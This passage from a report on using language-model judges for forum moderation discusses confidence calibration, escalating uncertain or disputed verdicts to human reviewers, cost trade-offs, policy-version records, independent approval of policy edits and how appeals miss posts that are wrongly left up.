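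Confidence scores can also identify posts for review. Hu found that setting aside the half of the items with the lowest confidence scores reduced the error rate on the rest for every model tested, though by different amounts. All six general-purpose models were overconfident. A simple correction made their confidence scores between 2.8 and 6 times better calibrated but left the items in the same order, so a forum that always reviews the least certain 10% of posts would review the same posts with or without the correction.

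Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained a small model to predict whether a judge's verdict is correct from the judge's probabilities and stated confidence. For GPT-4o-mini on a set of text posts, this model sent 148 verdicts to people, while the best simple confidence rule sent 331. The model was also better at telling correct verdicts from wrong ones. The results on videos were mixed.

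They also report that expected costs fell from $132 to $38 in that test, but their formula adds a cost for every missed error and subtracts one for every caught error, so each catch counts twice. In their experiments, a human review cost about 64% as much as an undetected error. If each error counts once and reviewers are always right, a review is worth its cost only when the judge is more than 64% likely to be wrong. For serious harms, such as threats, an undetected error costs far more, so a review is worth its cost even when the judge is much less likely to be wrong.

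The judge in this system can also output a reason for its uncertainty. If the post lacks context, it goes to a senior reviewer. If the policy doesn't cover the case, the forum can revise the policy. Flagging these cases would help the forum find unclear rules before members argue about them.

Disagreement between judges is another possible signal. In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) gave one model five roles, such as protecting people from harm or defending free expression, and compared the roles' verdicts and reasons on 1,000 social media comments. They were especially interested in comments where the roles gave similar reasons but reached different verdicts. Given one comment that strongly divided human annotators and one that didn't, their method ranked the divisive one higher 72% of the time, compared with 66% for simply counting how the roles' verdicts split.

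In a collection of online comments, *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) found almost no relationship between how much people disagreed about a comment and the risk of a damaging decision. For one model, the signal that best identified disputed comments differed from the one that best reduced damage. A forum has to decide whether its moderators should settle contested posts or catch damaging mistakes, because one review queue may not do both.

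Escalating only disagreements also misses the errors that judges share. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9% of those verdicts were wrong. To find these errors, people need to check a random sample of posts on which the judges agree.

### Records, approval and appeals

To trace a flip to its cause, a platform should record the policy version behind each verdict, as full text or an identifying hash, along with the task instruction, model version, output settings and date. The Judge Card covers several of these for a test, but the platform needs them for everyday verdicts too. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) also includes unreadable answers, and how the software handles them, in an audit. If the software counts an unreadable answer as "no violation", a formatting fault will make the judge look more lenient.

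The record should include the prediction from step 1 of the test, the results and the name of whoever approved the edit, who should not be the editor. Someone who can revise and retest without limit will eventually get a bad edit through. If each harmful edit has an independent 20% chance of passing, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten will pass. A second person could choose the posts from outside the benchmark and hold some back for a single final run. Separate approval takes less work than correcting thousands of verdicts later, though there is little evidence on how much damage it prevents in practice.

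When a member appeals, the reviewer should see which version of the policy led to the decision. If the forum later discovers that an edit was faulty, it can use its records to find every verdict made under the edited version, run the earlier version on the same posts, and send a moderator any post that gets a different verdict, even if its author never complained.

Appeals reveal wrongful removals much better than they reveal posts wrongly left up, because members have a reason to contest a removal but seldom object when their own post is allowed. In 12 of the 14 flips in the invented test, the judge allowed a post that it would have removed under the old policy. The forum would therefore probably receive very few appeals after the edit, even though its members were being insulted more often.
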